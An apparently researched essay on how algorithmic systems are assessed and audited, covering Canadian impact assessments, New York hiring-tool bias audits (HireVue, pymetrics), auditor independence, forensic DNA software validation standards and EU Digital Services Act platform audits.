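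Strangely, the Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it isn't sure about. But for questions about risk, a department that knows little about its system may get a lower impact level than one that has investigated its system thoroughly.

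Other parts of the process are stricter than what many of the privacy professionals described. Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They must consult lawyers from the concept stage and publish the final version. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that they must also publish the peer review before launch for systems at level 2 and above. Respondents to the Government of Canada's questionnaire name themselves, the senior official responsible and the teams consulted, so there is someone to ask about the answers.

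### What the published Canadian assessments contain

Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to do one. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them on immigration systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

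Comparing these numbers with Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, can't show how many required assessments are missing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found 409 systems in the register, from 42 organisations, but 86 per cent were for internal use and many were still in development. Tools that summarise documents or translate emails may never contribute to a decision about a client, so they may not need an assessment.

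*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a department's published assessment of a tool that reads reviews of employees. The assessment consisted largely of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stakes were very high, and contained little about why the tool might go wrong.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The immigration department put the system at level 2 and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system makes no refusals. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The department referred to bias tests and other safeguards, but had left many of the documents unpublished.

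The peer review, by Canada's National Research Council, was more informative. The reviewers explained that the model was a decision tree, a series of simple branching rules. They praised the documentation and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain, which seems reasonable for a system that affects people's visas. However, the reviewers paid much less attention to how officers made decisions than to the model.

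Das and colleagues then compared the assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. People described waiting most of a year or longer, with job offers at stake. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared another refusal. The researchers conclude that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts they collected were specifically about these visas, so their sample was small. Nothing in the posts shows that the sorting system caused a delay or refusal, but they describe a possible harm that the department could have investigated.

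### A welfare tool in a Dutch municipality

The Netherlands has its own method for assessing fundamental rights, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, published in 2022. It is meant to get people inside an organisation to discuss a system, ideally with citizens and civil society groups. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how one unnamed municipality had used it.

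The municipality had assessed Avola, software that applies the rules of welfare law to an applicant's details and recommends whether the person is eligible. Unlike many AI systems, it doesn't learn from data, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Its recommendation can still be wrong if somebody translated the law into code incorrectly or the applicant's records are out of date. A caseworker who thinks the software simply applies the law might not notice the error.

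The researchers read the assessment and found no evidence of violations of fundamental rights, but they did find some poor answers. When asked which measures of error the municipality used, the respondent wrote that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Nobody was tracking the error rate, so the respondent probably could not have known this. Another answer mentioned "legal tests" before launch without explaining them.

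A member of the municipality's staff said such gaps were due to a lack of expertise or resources. The municipality also lacked the capacity to involve citizens or civil society groups. The supplier may have tested the software more thoroughly than the form shows, but the municipality's political leaders rely on these assessments when they decide whether to approve a system, and an answer like the one on errors gives them very little information.

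Outsiders had even less information, and in its public register of algorithms the municipality answered only "Yes" to whether it had done the assessment. Staff from civil society groups wanted to know who had taken part, when, and whether the assessment applied to the current version of the software. They could request the document under freedom of information law, but would then get the same vague answers.

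### Whether assessments can work if firms treat them as paperwork

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst considered this problem in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), mainly with private companies in mind. He distinguishes two aims of an assessment, which are to make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it and to leave a record policymakers can learn from.

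Impact assessments depend on the company, because its staff know how the system works and what alternatives they rejected, while a regulator usually does not. A law therefore has to leave the company some discretion and rely on its cooperation. But companies want to make money, and the fear of liability that deters some of them from audits also gives them good reason to write an assessment that is formally complete but contains very little information.

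Selbst expects the first aim to be difficult to achieve in the short term, but thinks the records can inform later rules even if companies comply imperfectly. He argues that writing them can also help, over time, to change what people in the industry consider normal practice.

The privacy interviews give some support to the hope for internal change. Eight interviewees said that assessments help an organisation see what it is doing with data, and six said that they raise awareness of data protection. But eleven named compliance and governance as a main benefit. The interviewees also do assessments for a living, so they may be inclined to see value in them. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen (2025), which found that having to fill in an entry in Dutch algorithm registers similarly pushed organisations to take stock of their algorithms and the risks.

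Policymakers can learn from the records, as Selbst hopes, only if they can read them. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed publishing assessments, ten said organisations did not publish them and five said they published theirs. Canada's rule has the advantage that the visa assessment, though thin, was public, so researchers could point out what was missing.

### How assessors turn harms into "impacts"

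Even a company that cooperates fully has to decide what to assess. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is partly a product of the assessment process. People experience harms, such as losing a home or missing a parent's visit. Assessors translate some of these into categories and measures that their organisation can act on, and those become the impacts. Metcalf and colleagues call this "co-construction", because the people who design, carry out and respond to an assessment all help to determine what counts as an impact. Harms are real whether or not anyone assesses them, but a harm that the assessment leaves out may never influence a decision.

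Canada's algorithmic impact assessment gives up to 55 points for its section on data and up to 52 for its section on impact. Two systems that affect people in the same way could therefore receive different impact levels because one uses more sensitive data. Sensitive data is a reasonable concern, but the score measures a mixture of things that the government chose to combine.

Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessors need workable measures, since a department can't act on an unlimited list of harms. But they worry that organisations will choose measures that are convenient for them and too far removed from what people suffer. They recommend defining impacts as close to the actual harms as possible, with help from the communities affected. For the visa system, this might mean measuring how long applicants in each group wait and asking them how the wait affects them.

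## Who chooses, pays and instructs the auditor

Nobody expects an organisation that writes its own impact assessment to be independent. Companies that hire an outside firm to audit their software often do call the firm independent, and it can be hard to tell what they mean. The word covers at least six questions:

- *Appointment* - Who picks the auditor, and who can replace them next year?
- *Pay* - Who pays, and could the payment depend on the result?
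- *Scope* - Who decides what the auditor examines and which definition of fairness they use?
- *Access* - Who decides which data, code and people the auditor sees?
- *Publication* - Who may release the findings, edit them or talk about them?
- *Other business* - Does the auditor also sell the company advice, or hope to?

An auditor can be free in some respects and constrained in others. *Gender Shades* chose which companies to test and published its findings, but had only black-box access. An internal auditor may have far more access but still need permission to publish anything. A hired firm's access and freedom depend largely on a contract that outsiders rarely see.

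New York City's Local Law 144 sets the audit's main calculation, so a client can't ask for an easier one, and excludes auditors with certain ties to the employer or vendor. But the company under audit can still choose and pay the auditor.

### How auditors in New York see their role

In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) asked people working under Local Law 144 what they thought an auditor was. They sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part. Some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules through civil society groups, so they already had views on the subject.

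The interviewees worked in four roles, some in more than one. Some prepared companies for an audit, for example by helping them collect the right data. Others did the audit and wrote the report. A third group also advised clients on how to reduce any bias. Two people offered to certify that somebody had done an audit properly, and both did audits too.

Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Two thought that earning money from audits could make it harder to be independent. Some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The city's final rule does not count an employer's own staff as independent, so these audits should not have qualified. But employers don't have to send their audits to the city, so probably no one would notice.

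Interviewees disagreed most sharply about whether an auditor should also advise its client. One, from a law firm, saw no conflict. Two others thought an auditor should give a client only "a review, a score, or a grade". They refused to call themselves auditors because they wanted to give advice, which they also found paid better.

The city's rule excludes people who helped to develop the tool but doesn't mention advice. An auditor who tells a client to keep better records is probably still eligible, but one who picks the variables to remove from the model may not be. The rule gives little guidance on cases in between.

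Some vendors, including Harver and HireVue, decided to arrange the audits themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. Several employers can share one audit if it includes their data. This saves work, and a change to the vendor's algorithm affects all its customers. But when the vendor arranges the audit, an employer may rely on an auditor chosen by the company that wants to sell it the software.

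### What financial auditors may not sell

Accountants have also argued about whether auditors should advise the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting, and was afraid of losing a lucrative client. Many people think this contributed to the reckless accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of what AI auditors can learn from other industries.

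The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bans the auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to their audit clients, and requires audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of an audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. Under the independence rules, auditors may not help prepare the accounts they audit, and a regulator can fine those who break the rules or bar them from the industry. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed pointed out that what they saw in New York was far from this.

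The Act did not stop companies from paying their auditors, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that this is still normal in finance. The framework counts an auditor as independent if they have no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays them under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

BABL AI, the firm behind the framework, appeals to the financial auditing model in its own audits. In its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers a pymetrics hiring tool, the lead auditor wrote that BABL AI met the Sarbanes-Oxley definition of independence and that the payment of fees was "unrelated to the decision rendered".

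A fee of this kind removes the most obvious temptation, to approve a tool in order to get paid for the current audit, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) records that the firm audited the same product again in July 2025, by which time Harver owned it. Nothing in either document suggests that BABL AI was lenient with its client. But financial auditors who claim to be independent answer to an oversight board, and no equivalent body oversees AI auditors in New York.

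### HireVue's audit and its press release

Two audits from 2020, before any law required them, show how much the terms of an audit can differ even when the audited company pays. HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, it told Fortune (2019) in December 2019 that it was choosing an independent auditor. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

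ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports that the firm examined one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then worked with HireVue to rank the concerns they raised and plan how to address them.

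The audit led to at least one change. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score, usually because the candidate was inaudible or the answer was too short. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mostly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue decided to have the algorithm score these answers, which closed the gap. It is less clear whether this helped the candidates, since they lost a human reviewer and the report doesn't compare their scores before and after.

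HireVue published the results on 12 January 2021. In its press release, it quoted the audit as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). In ORCAA's report, that sentence begins with "The assessments", which refers to the ready-made ones. HireVue also called the audited case "representative", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" and that the audit was not comprehensive.

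Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, then at the monitoring company Arthur, said that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue replied that it had made the report available and had named the specific case in its press release, which is true. In *Industry leadership* (2021), a post on the company's blog, its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, used the narrower phrase "a representative pre-built assessment", which is easier to defend. But a customer who read only the press release could easily have thought ORCAA had cleared all of HireVue's assessments.

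HireVue also announced in the press release that it had dropped facial analysis from its new assessments. It described this as a separate decision, and ORCAA's report confirms that the change began before the audit. Readers of Fortune's headline, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), might still have given the auditors some of the credit.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the narrow scope. Raji, Xu and colleagues write that HireVue controlled it. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access in any way. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. ORCAA's report partly supports both accounts, since ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case but let it decide which one.

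O'Neil might have clarified this, but she told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. HireVue could therefore describe the audit in public without its auditor being able to correct the description. Anyone who wanted to check the report had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

ORCAA also had reasons to stay on good terms with HireVue. The press release promised that the two companies would keep working together to improve HireVue's products. ORCAA's report praised HireVue for choosing to have an audit and accepted, without checking, HireVue's assurances about which fixes it had made. ORCAA disclosed this, and it might have written the same report with no prospect of further work, but readers can't know whether it would have.

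### The pymetrics audit and its contract

pymetrics also paid for its audit, but gave its auditors much more freedom to publish. The company sold a hiring tool based on online games. A client's best employees played the games, and the software then looked for applicants who played in a similar way. pymetrics said that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule, and researchers at Northeastern University checked this in the summer of 2020. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, later put the contract, the budget and most of the final report online in *Algorithm Audits*.

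Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) write in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they accepted payment for their audit because few academics or journalists could afford to work for free, and because graduate students would have worked unpaid. They acknowledge that working for free would have looked more independent. They took the money as a grant to the university instead of fees to themselves, and say all of it was paid before they delivered their findings.

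The final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describes pymetrics's payments to Northeastern University as "up-front", but their contract split the $104,465 into three equal parts. The first was due on signing, the second on 30 April 2020 and the third within 30 days of the project's end on 31 July. The report was due within 60 days of the same date, so the timetable put the last payment after the testing but before the report. The work plan also included a meeting to discuss the main findings, and the contract didn't require pymetrics to finish paying before that meeting.

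The terms on publication were stronger. pymetrics could see a draft 30 days in advance, ask the university to remove confidential information and add a description of any problems it was fixing. It could not otherwise edit or block the findings, and it could share the final report only in full. At the company's request, the researchers did remove one section that explained in detail how pymetrics built its models, but they published a less detailed version in their paper.

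Before starting, the researchers agreed not to question several of pymetrics' choices. They accepted the four-fifths rule as the test of fairness and did not check combinations of sex and race, such as Black men or Asian women. The company had wanted to explore these, but the parties feared legal trouble if pymetrics chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not require. Three years later, New York made employers publish ratios for these combinations.

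The researchers also did not examine whether the games predicted how well people would do the job, which, as computer scientists, they felt unqualified to judge. This is a large gap, because a tool that picked applicants at random from a big enough pool would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule but would be useless to employers and unfair to good candidates.

Within these limits, the audit was thorough. The researchers had the source code and the records of seven completed projects, including the full data for one. They tried to trick the software into approving a biased model by feeding it manipulated data about a client's employees, but failed. But they found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias check and releasing a model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The researchers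 considered this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

Some of the safeguards were weaker than they sound. The company, pymetrics, knew about at least one kind of test in advance, because the published work plan mentions training models on artificial samples made up entirely of white men. Wilson, however, writes that pymetrics did not know beforehand which tests the auditors planned. The company also drew the random sample of five projects itself, and the researchers assumed that what they received was genuine. They partly checked this by watching a staff member build and release a model.

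The contract also asked the auditors to suggest improvements, so they were advisers too. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that these four did not alter the methods or results, and the auditors wrote the final report alone.

Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that letting pymetrics help to frame the questions compromised the auditors' independence. They have a point about scope. However, anyone can read the pymetrics contract and decide how much this matters, whereas nobody outside HireVue and ORCAA could read the contract for HireVue's audit. The pymetrics audit was more independent than HireVue's when it came to publication and probably pay, but not the appointment of the auditors.

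### Why letting clients choose may lower standards

Neither case shows that money changed a finding. The main argument against letting companies hire their own auditors is about what happens over many audits, as firms compete for work:

1. Companies choose and pay their own auditors.
2. They prefer auditors who are likely to give them a good result.
3. Auditors have enough discretion to be lenient, and outsiders seldom find out.
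4. Lenient auditors therefore win more clients, and stricter ones have to relax or lose business.

If all four are true, standards will fall even if every auditor starts out honest. A firm could accept a narrower scope or put a worrying result in gentler words, without taking a bribe or falsifying a number.

Third-party algorithm audits are done by a separate organisation. In most of them today, companies choose and pay their auditors, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*

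There is less direct evidence that companies look for lenient auditors. O'Neil told The Markup that she loses work most often because companies fear legal liability. These companies avoid auditors altogether, but if they had to have an audit, the same fear would give them a reason to prefer a lenient one. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, said she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. Those companies could look for another auditor who would agree to the review.

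Most of the evidence that auditors respond to these pressures comes from other industries. Raji, Xu and colleagues collected studies of several:

| Setting | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Car emissions tests | Owners were less likely to return to a station that had not given their car a good result |
| Car emissions tests | Stations with more chances to sell other services passed more cars that did not meet the standard |
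| Financial audits | Quality was lower when clients seemed willing to buy other services in future |
| Nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers | Auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before |
| Credit ratings | Teams that dealt directly with clients were less accurate |
| Advice on executive pay | Consultants recommended higher pay for chief executives when they also sold other services |
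| Expert reports on takeovers | The chance to sell other services made no difference to quality |

They also cite a randomised trial in India in which pollution auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them. Except for the study of takeovers, the results point the same way, though they come from very different kinds of work. I would be surprised if AI auditors were not influenced in the same way.

 

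But the comparison with car testing is imperfect. Local Law 144 has no passing mark, so an employer gains less from a lenient auditor than a driver who needs a pass does. Some companies also want to find discrimination before a court does, and would waste their money on an auditor who missed it. The comparison depends most on whether strict AI auditors lose clients to lenient ones, which no study in Raji, Xu and colleagues' review measures.

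### What closeness to the client can offer

Several of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed thought looser rules on independence would make audits better. One said that doing a better audit required working closely with clients on how they managed their data. This is a serious point, because it can be hard to get usable data at all.

The interviewees described other benefits for clients. The same auditor said audits got companies thinking about responsible AI and left them with a single document describing the system. Another said such a document helped staff across the company see that they could have a say in how it used AI. The researchers did not interview the clients separately to check the auditors' accounts. One interviewee admitted that job candidates' needs were very different from a company's, and did not think it was the firm's job to meet both.

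Clients could get much of this help from someone other than their auditor. New York already has firms that prepare companies for an audit and leave the audit to others. Paying two firms costs more, which may be hard on a small employer, but it avoids asking auditors to judge data practices they helped set up.

Another reply is that auditors have reputations to protect. A firm known for approving anything would have little to sell, since its approval would reassure nobody. When New York consulted on its rules, auditing firms argued for independent audits, partly because they thought such audits would be more trustworthy. The criticism of HireVue shows that a misleading claim can backfire.

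But reputation works only if people can tell good audits from bad ones. The critics could compare HireVue's press release with ORCAA's report because they could read the report. The Markup found that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports, so most weak audits would never damage anyone's reputation. Arthur Andersen also had a valuable reputation, and it still signed off Enron's accounts.

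The best argument for keeping auditors close to the organisations they audit is probably that insiders know more. Raji, Xu and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between expertise and bias. An auditor might need a long time to understand how data about housing adverts moves through a large platform, and would have to start again if rotation rules required them to switch to another organisation. Similarly, studies of food safety have found that frequent visits make inspectors more expert but also expose them more to social pressure and even bribery. The evidence on rotating financial auditors is mixed.

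*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* suggests that the company's own team test the system and an outside auditor check how well the team did so. The paper argues that this can make the outside auditor more independent, because auditors who run their own tests may be too attached to them to judge them fairly. BABL AI's 2023 audit of pymetrics followed this pattern and gave an opinion on testing that the company had presented. The drawback is that the company produces the evidence, so the outside auditor needs enough access to notice if something is missing.

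### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the usual yes-or-no answer with grades from 0 to 3. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, which are systems that take actions with little supervision. The first of these grades depends on who controls the auditor. Self-review gets a 0, review by a second team in the same chain of command gets a 1, and review by a separate organisation paid by the auditee gets a 2. A 3 requires that someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has an enforceable right of access.

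This is more informative than the word "independent" on a company's website, but it would put ORCAA and the Northeastern researchers on the same step, as separate organisations paid by the auditee, even though only the researchers were free to discuss their findings. A reader deciding how far to trust an audit still needs separate answers about scope and publication.

The other two grades concern evidence and technology. An audit scores badly on evidence if the company could have altered its records without anyone noticing. It scores badly on technology if the auditor is itself an AI system that shares components, such as the underlying model, with the system it audits, because the two are likely to have the same blind spots. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit by an auditor with no financial ties could still get a 0.

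Adding more AI auditors does little to help if they tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to show this:

Effective number of auditors = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The real correlation would depend on the systems involved, and a company that bought its auditing software from the supplier of its hiring software would have good reason to measure it.

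## What the system is judged against and whose harms count

Even an independent auditor needs a standard to judge the system against. If an auditor tells a bank that its loan model treats women "reasonably well", that is useful advice, because the bank's managers can ask what it means, look at the figures and decide whether to change the model. A customer or regulator learns very little from it, because almost any result would fit. If the auditor instead wrote that the approval rate for women is at least 90 per cent of the rate for men, another auditor could check the claim and might find it false. Assurance depends on checkable claims like this one, which require somebody to choose a threshold.

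Local Law 144 sets no passing mark and leaves that choice to employers, and private audits often leave it to the client. When auditors in the study by Schiff and colleagues built models that traded accuracy against fairness, the client decided which threshold or model to use. Many auditors said there was no standard test even for a problem as common as bias. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and then sort models into fair and unfair ones, but he said he "abandoned this idea" after doing some reading.

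Criteria can also change between audits. An American auditor who returned to systems she had audited found that the field was moving too fast for her to rely on the previous year's metrics. Changing the metrics may have made the later audits better, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the systems have improved.

By 2022 auditors had more documents to draw on than earlier research had found. Schiff and colleagues' interviewees mentioned dozens of laws, standards and frameworks, and converged to some extent on the EU's AI Act and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. But even a formal standard can leave open what a system should be judged against or whose harms count.

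### A standard for software that analyses DNA

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. The standard covers probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use to analyse complex DNA evidence, such as a swab from a shoe that several people have touched.

An analyst gives the software data from the crime scene sample and from a suspect, along with an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

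Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample ÷ probability of the evidence if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample as if it isn't. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect's DNA isn't in the sample. In a false positive, the software links someone to a sample that doesn't contain their DNA, and in a false negative it clears someone whose DNA is there.

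A laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases. Jin and colleagues treat this testing, known as internal validation, as an audit. It is meant to show which samples the software can handle, for example mixtures of DNA from up to three people. Two federal courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, the court treated the software's compliance with standards, including those of the ASB, as a reason to admit the evidence. A weak standard could therefore help unreliable evidence reach a jury.

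The researchers found five validation reports in a public repository, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. All of them were about STRmix, which its developers say laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. All five reports complied when the researchers interpreted each requirement as generously as they could, but they fell short of the aims set out in the standard and its factsheet.

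Three of the reports are older than the standard and only Maryland's claims to comply with it, so the study is about what the standard would allow and can't show that laboratories tried to follow it and failed. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly. The researchers estimate that around 100 such reports exist, so these five may not be typical. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they know it unusually well and may view it more critically than a laboratory would.

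### How the laboratories could comply and still fall short

Jin and colleagues divide an audit into five stages: choosing its scope, setting expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and reporting them.

The standard was meant to get laboratories to test the software together with the people who use it, because a wrong estimate of the number of contributors can lead to a wrong result. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case wouldn't know. When New York used analysts' estimates in its later validation, they were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples, and several of these samples produced false negatives. New York also wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain errors, but did not test this. In Colorado, the software's developer appears to have done at least part of the validation, so the laboratory's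 own analysts may not have entered the estimates.

The choice of samples also affected the scope. Relatives have similar DNA, so a mixture that includes relatives is more likely to produce a false positive. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures to test this. The other reports only mention that their samples shared varying amounts of DNA features, which is true of nearly any set of mixtures.

At the second stage, the standard's definition of validation refers to "predetermined specifications", so a laboratory should decide in advance how well the software has to perform. Most of the reports gave no figure for this. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though it had not said beforehand what it expected. A defence lawyer might well consider a false positive rate of 1.3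 per cent too high, but without a stated limit has nothing specific to challenge.

Some of the measurements were narrow. In all five validations, the laboratories tested accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest to analyse, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures. Precision is how much the ratio varies when the software runs again on the same data. Maryland tested it on one four-person sample and New York on eight samples with two to five contributors, and neither laboratory explained why its number was enough.

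The laboratories then had to judge the results. New York wrote in its earlier report that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix", and in its later one that errors were "not unexpected". In the five reports, no laboratory called an error unacceptable or used errors to rule out a type of sample. New York decided to treat likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, which would keep weak false positives out of court but not strong ones. Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those that had produced false negatives.

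The reports also left out information outsiders would need to check them. They often described samples as "varying" in the amount or proportions of DNA without giving the full range. New York's earlier report stated that people who had not contributed to a sample got very low ratios or zero, but its charts showed several false positives. It didn't publish the exact ratios.

### What "consider" and "address" allow

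Although ASB 018 says what a laboratory "shall" do, its requirements are often weak. For example, a laboratory must "consider" the effect of getting the number of contributors wrong. It can do this by entering a few wrong numbers and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It doesn't have to find out how many more people the software would wrongly link to a crime.

Similarly, laboratories must "address" accuracy and precision. Palm Beach didn't measure the precision of STRmix version 2.6.2 separately. It suggested that its earlier validation of version 2.4 and its other tests of the new version were sufficient. That might be reasonable if little had changed between the versions, but the requirement to "address" precision doesn't oblige the laboratory to show that.

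The standard creates another gap by putting the software's performance and the information that users enter under separate requirements. A laboratory can therefore measure performance with perfect inputs, examine the effect of imperfect inputs in a separate exercise, and never find out how well the software performs with the inputs it will actually get.

The standard also doesn't require a laboratory to write down which cases it intends to analyse, even though its test samples have to represent those cases. None of the laboratories wrote this down, so Jin and colleagues could not check whether the samples were representative. They accepted general statements, such as a claim that the software was fit for its purpose.

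Because reports written before 2020 could pass, it seems that some laboratories could comply without changing anything. The standard advises laboratories to review old validations and add to them where necessary, but none of the three with older reports had uploaded an updated version. Laboratories already doing good work would not need to change, so compliance doesn't help a judge distinguish them from laboratories that needed to improve and didn't.

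### Who sets the benchmarks for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). They have until the end of December to meet the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

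Each company first has to assess the "systemic risks" of its own service. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right*, list four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and people's wellbeing

An outside auditor then checks this assessment and the company's compliance with its other duties under the Act. The company chooses the auditor, usually a large professional firm such as KPMG, EY or Deloitte. The auditor's conclusions can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the audit report is not positive, the company must take the necessary measures to carry out the auditor's recommendations (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

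In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out that under the Commission's detailed audit rules, the audited company also makes the first proposal for the benchmarks used to judge its compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark could be better can say so, but the conclusion is then "positive with comments". For example, if a platform proposed to review most reports of illegal content within a week, the auditor could recommend a day instead, and the platform would still pass.

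Terzis and colleagues worry that companies will choose auditors whose benchmarks are easy to meet, or that companies and auditors will settle on shared benchmarks over the years with little input from anyone else. This is the same problem as with auditor independence, except that it can arise even if the auditor applies the benchmark honestly.

The law also asks for a "reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing. It means less than certainty, and Terzis and colleagues could find no firm definition. Google told the Commission that different auditors might interpret it inconsistently. Booking.com said that other sectors generally reserve it for highly quantitative matters. Both companies had an interest in a less demanding audit, but their concern was valid. An auditor can count how many reports of illegal content a platform answered on time, but nobody has agreed how to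 measure a platform's effects on an election, so it is much harder to be reasonably sure that the platform has dealt with them.

An auditor who can't audit something may leave it out and explain why. Before the first audit reports came out, Terzis and colleagues predicted that auditors would use this rule to avoid the social questions that are hardest to measure.

### What the platform auditors concluded

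*Beyond the Checkbox* compared four reports from the first round, published in late 2024, on how auditors had checked three of the Act's rules. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not determine whether changes worked throughout the period |
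| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Said YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| No advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or politics | Found that advertisers could not select such data | Noted who was responsible for the data under the contract | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

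The law forbids profiling-based advertising to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, EY based this on the age the user had given. Under that definition, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult, and the platform could show them such advertising and still comply. Meta, which owns both platforms, had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, which is more than the law requires. But this protects only minors who were honest about their age or whom Meta identified in some other way.

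KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not verify something. The other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG also looked for evidence that TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked all year, whereas EY checked whether Facebook's existed, so the reports can't show that TikTok's users had less control than Facebook's.

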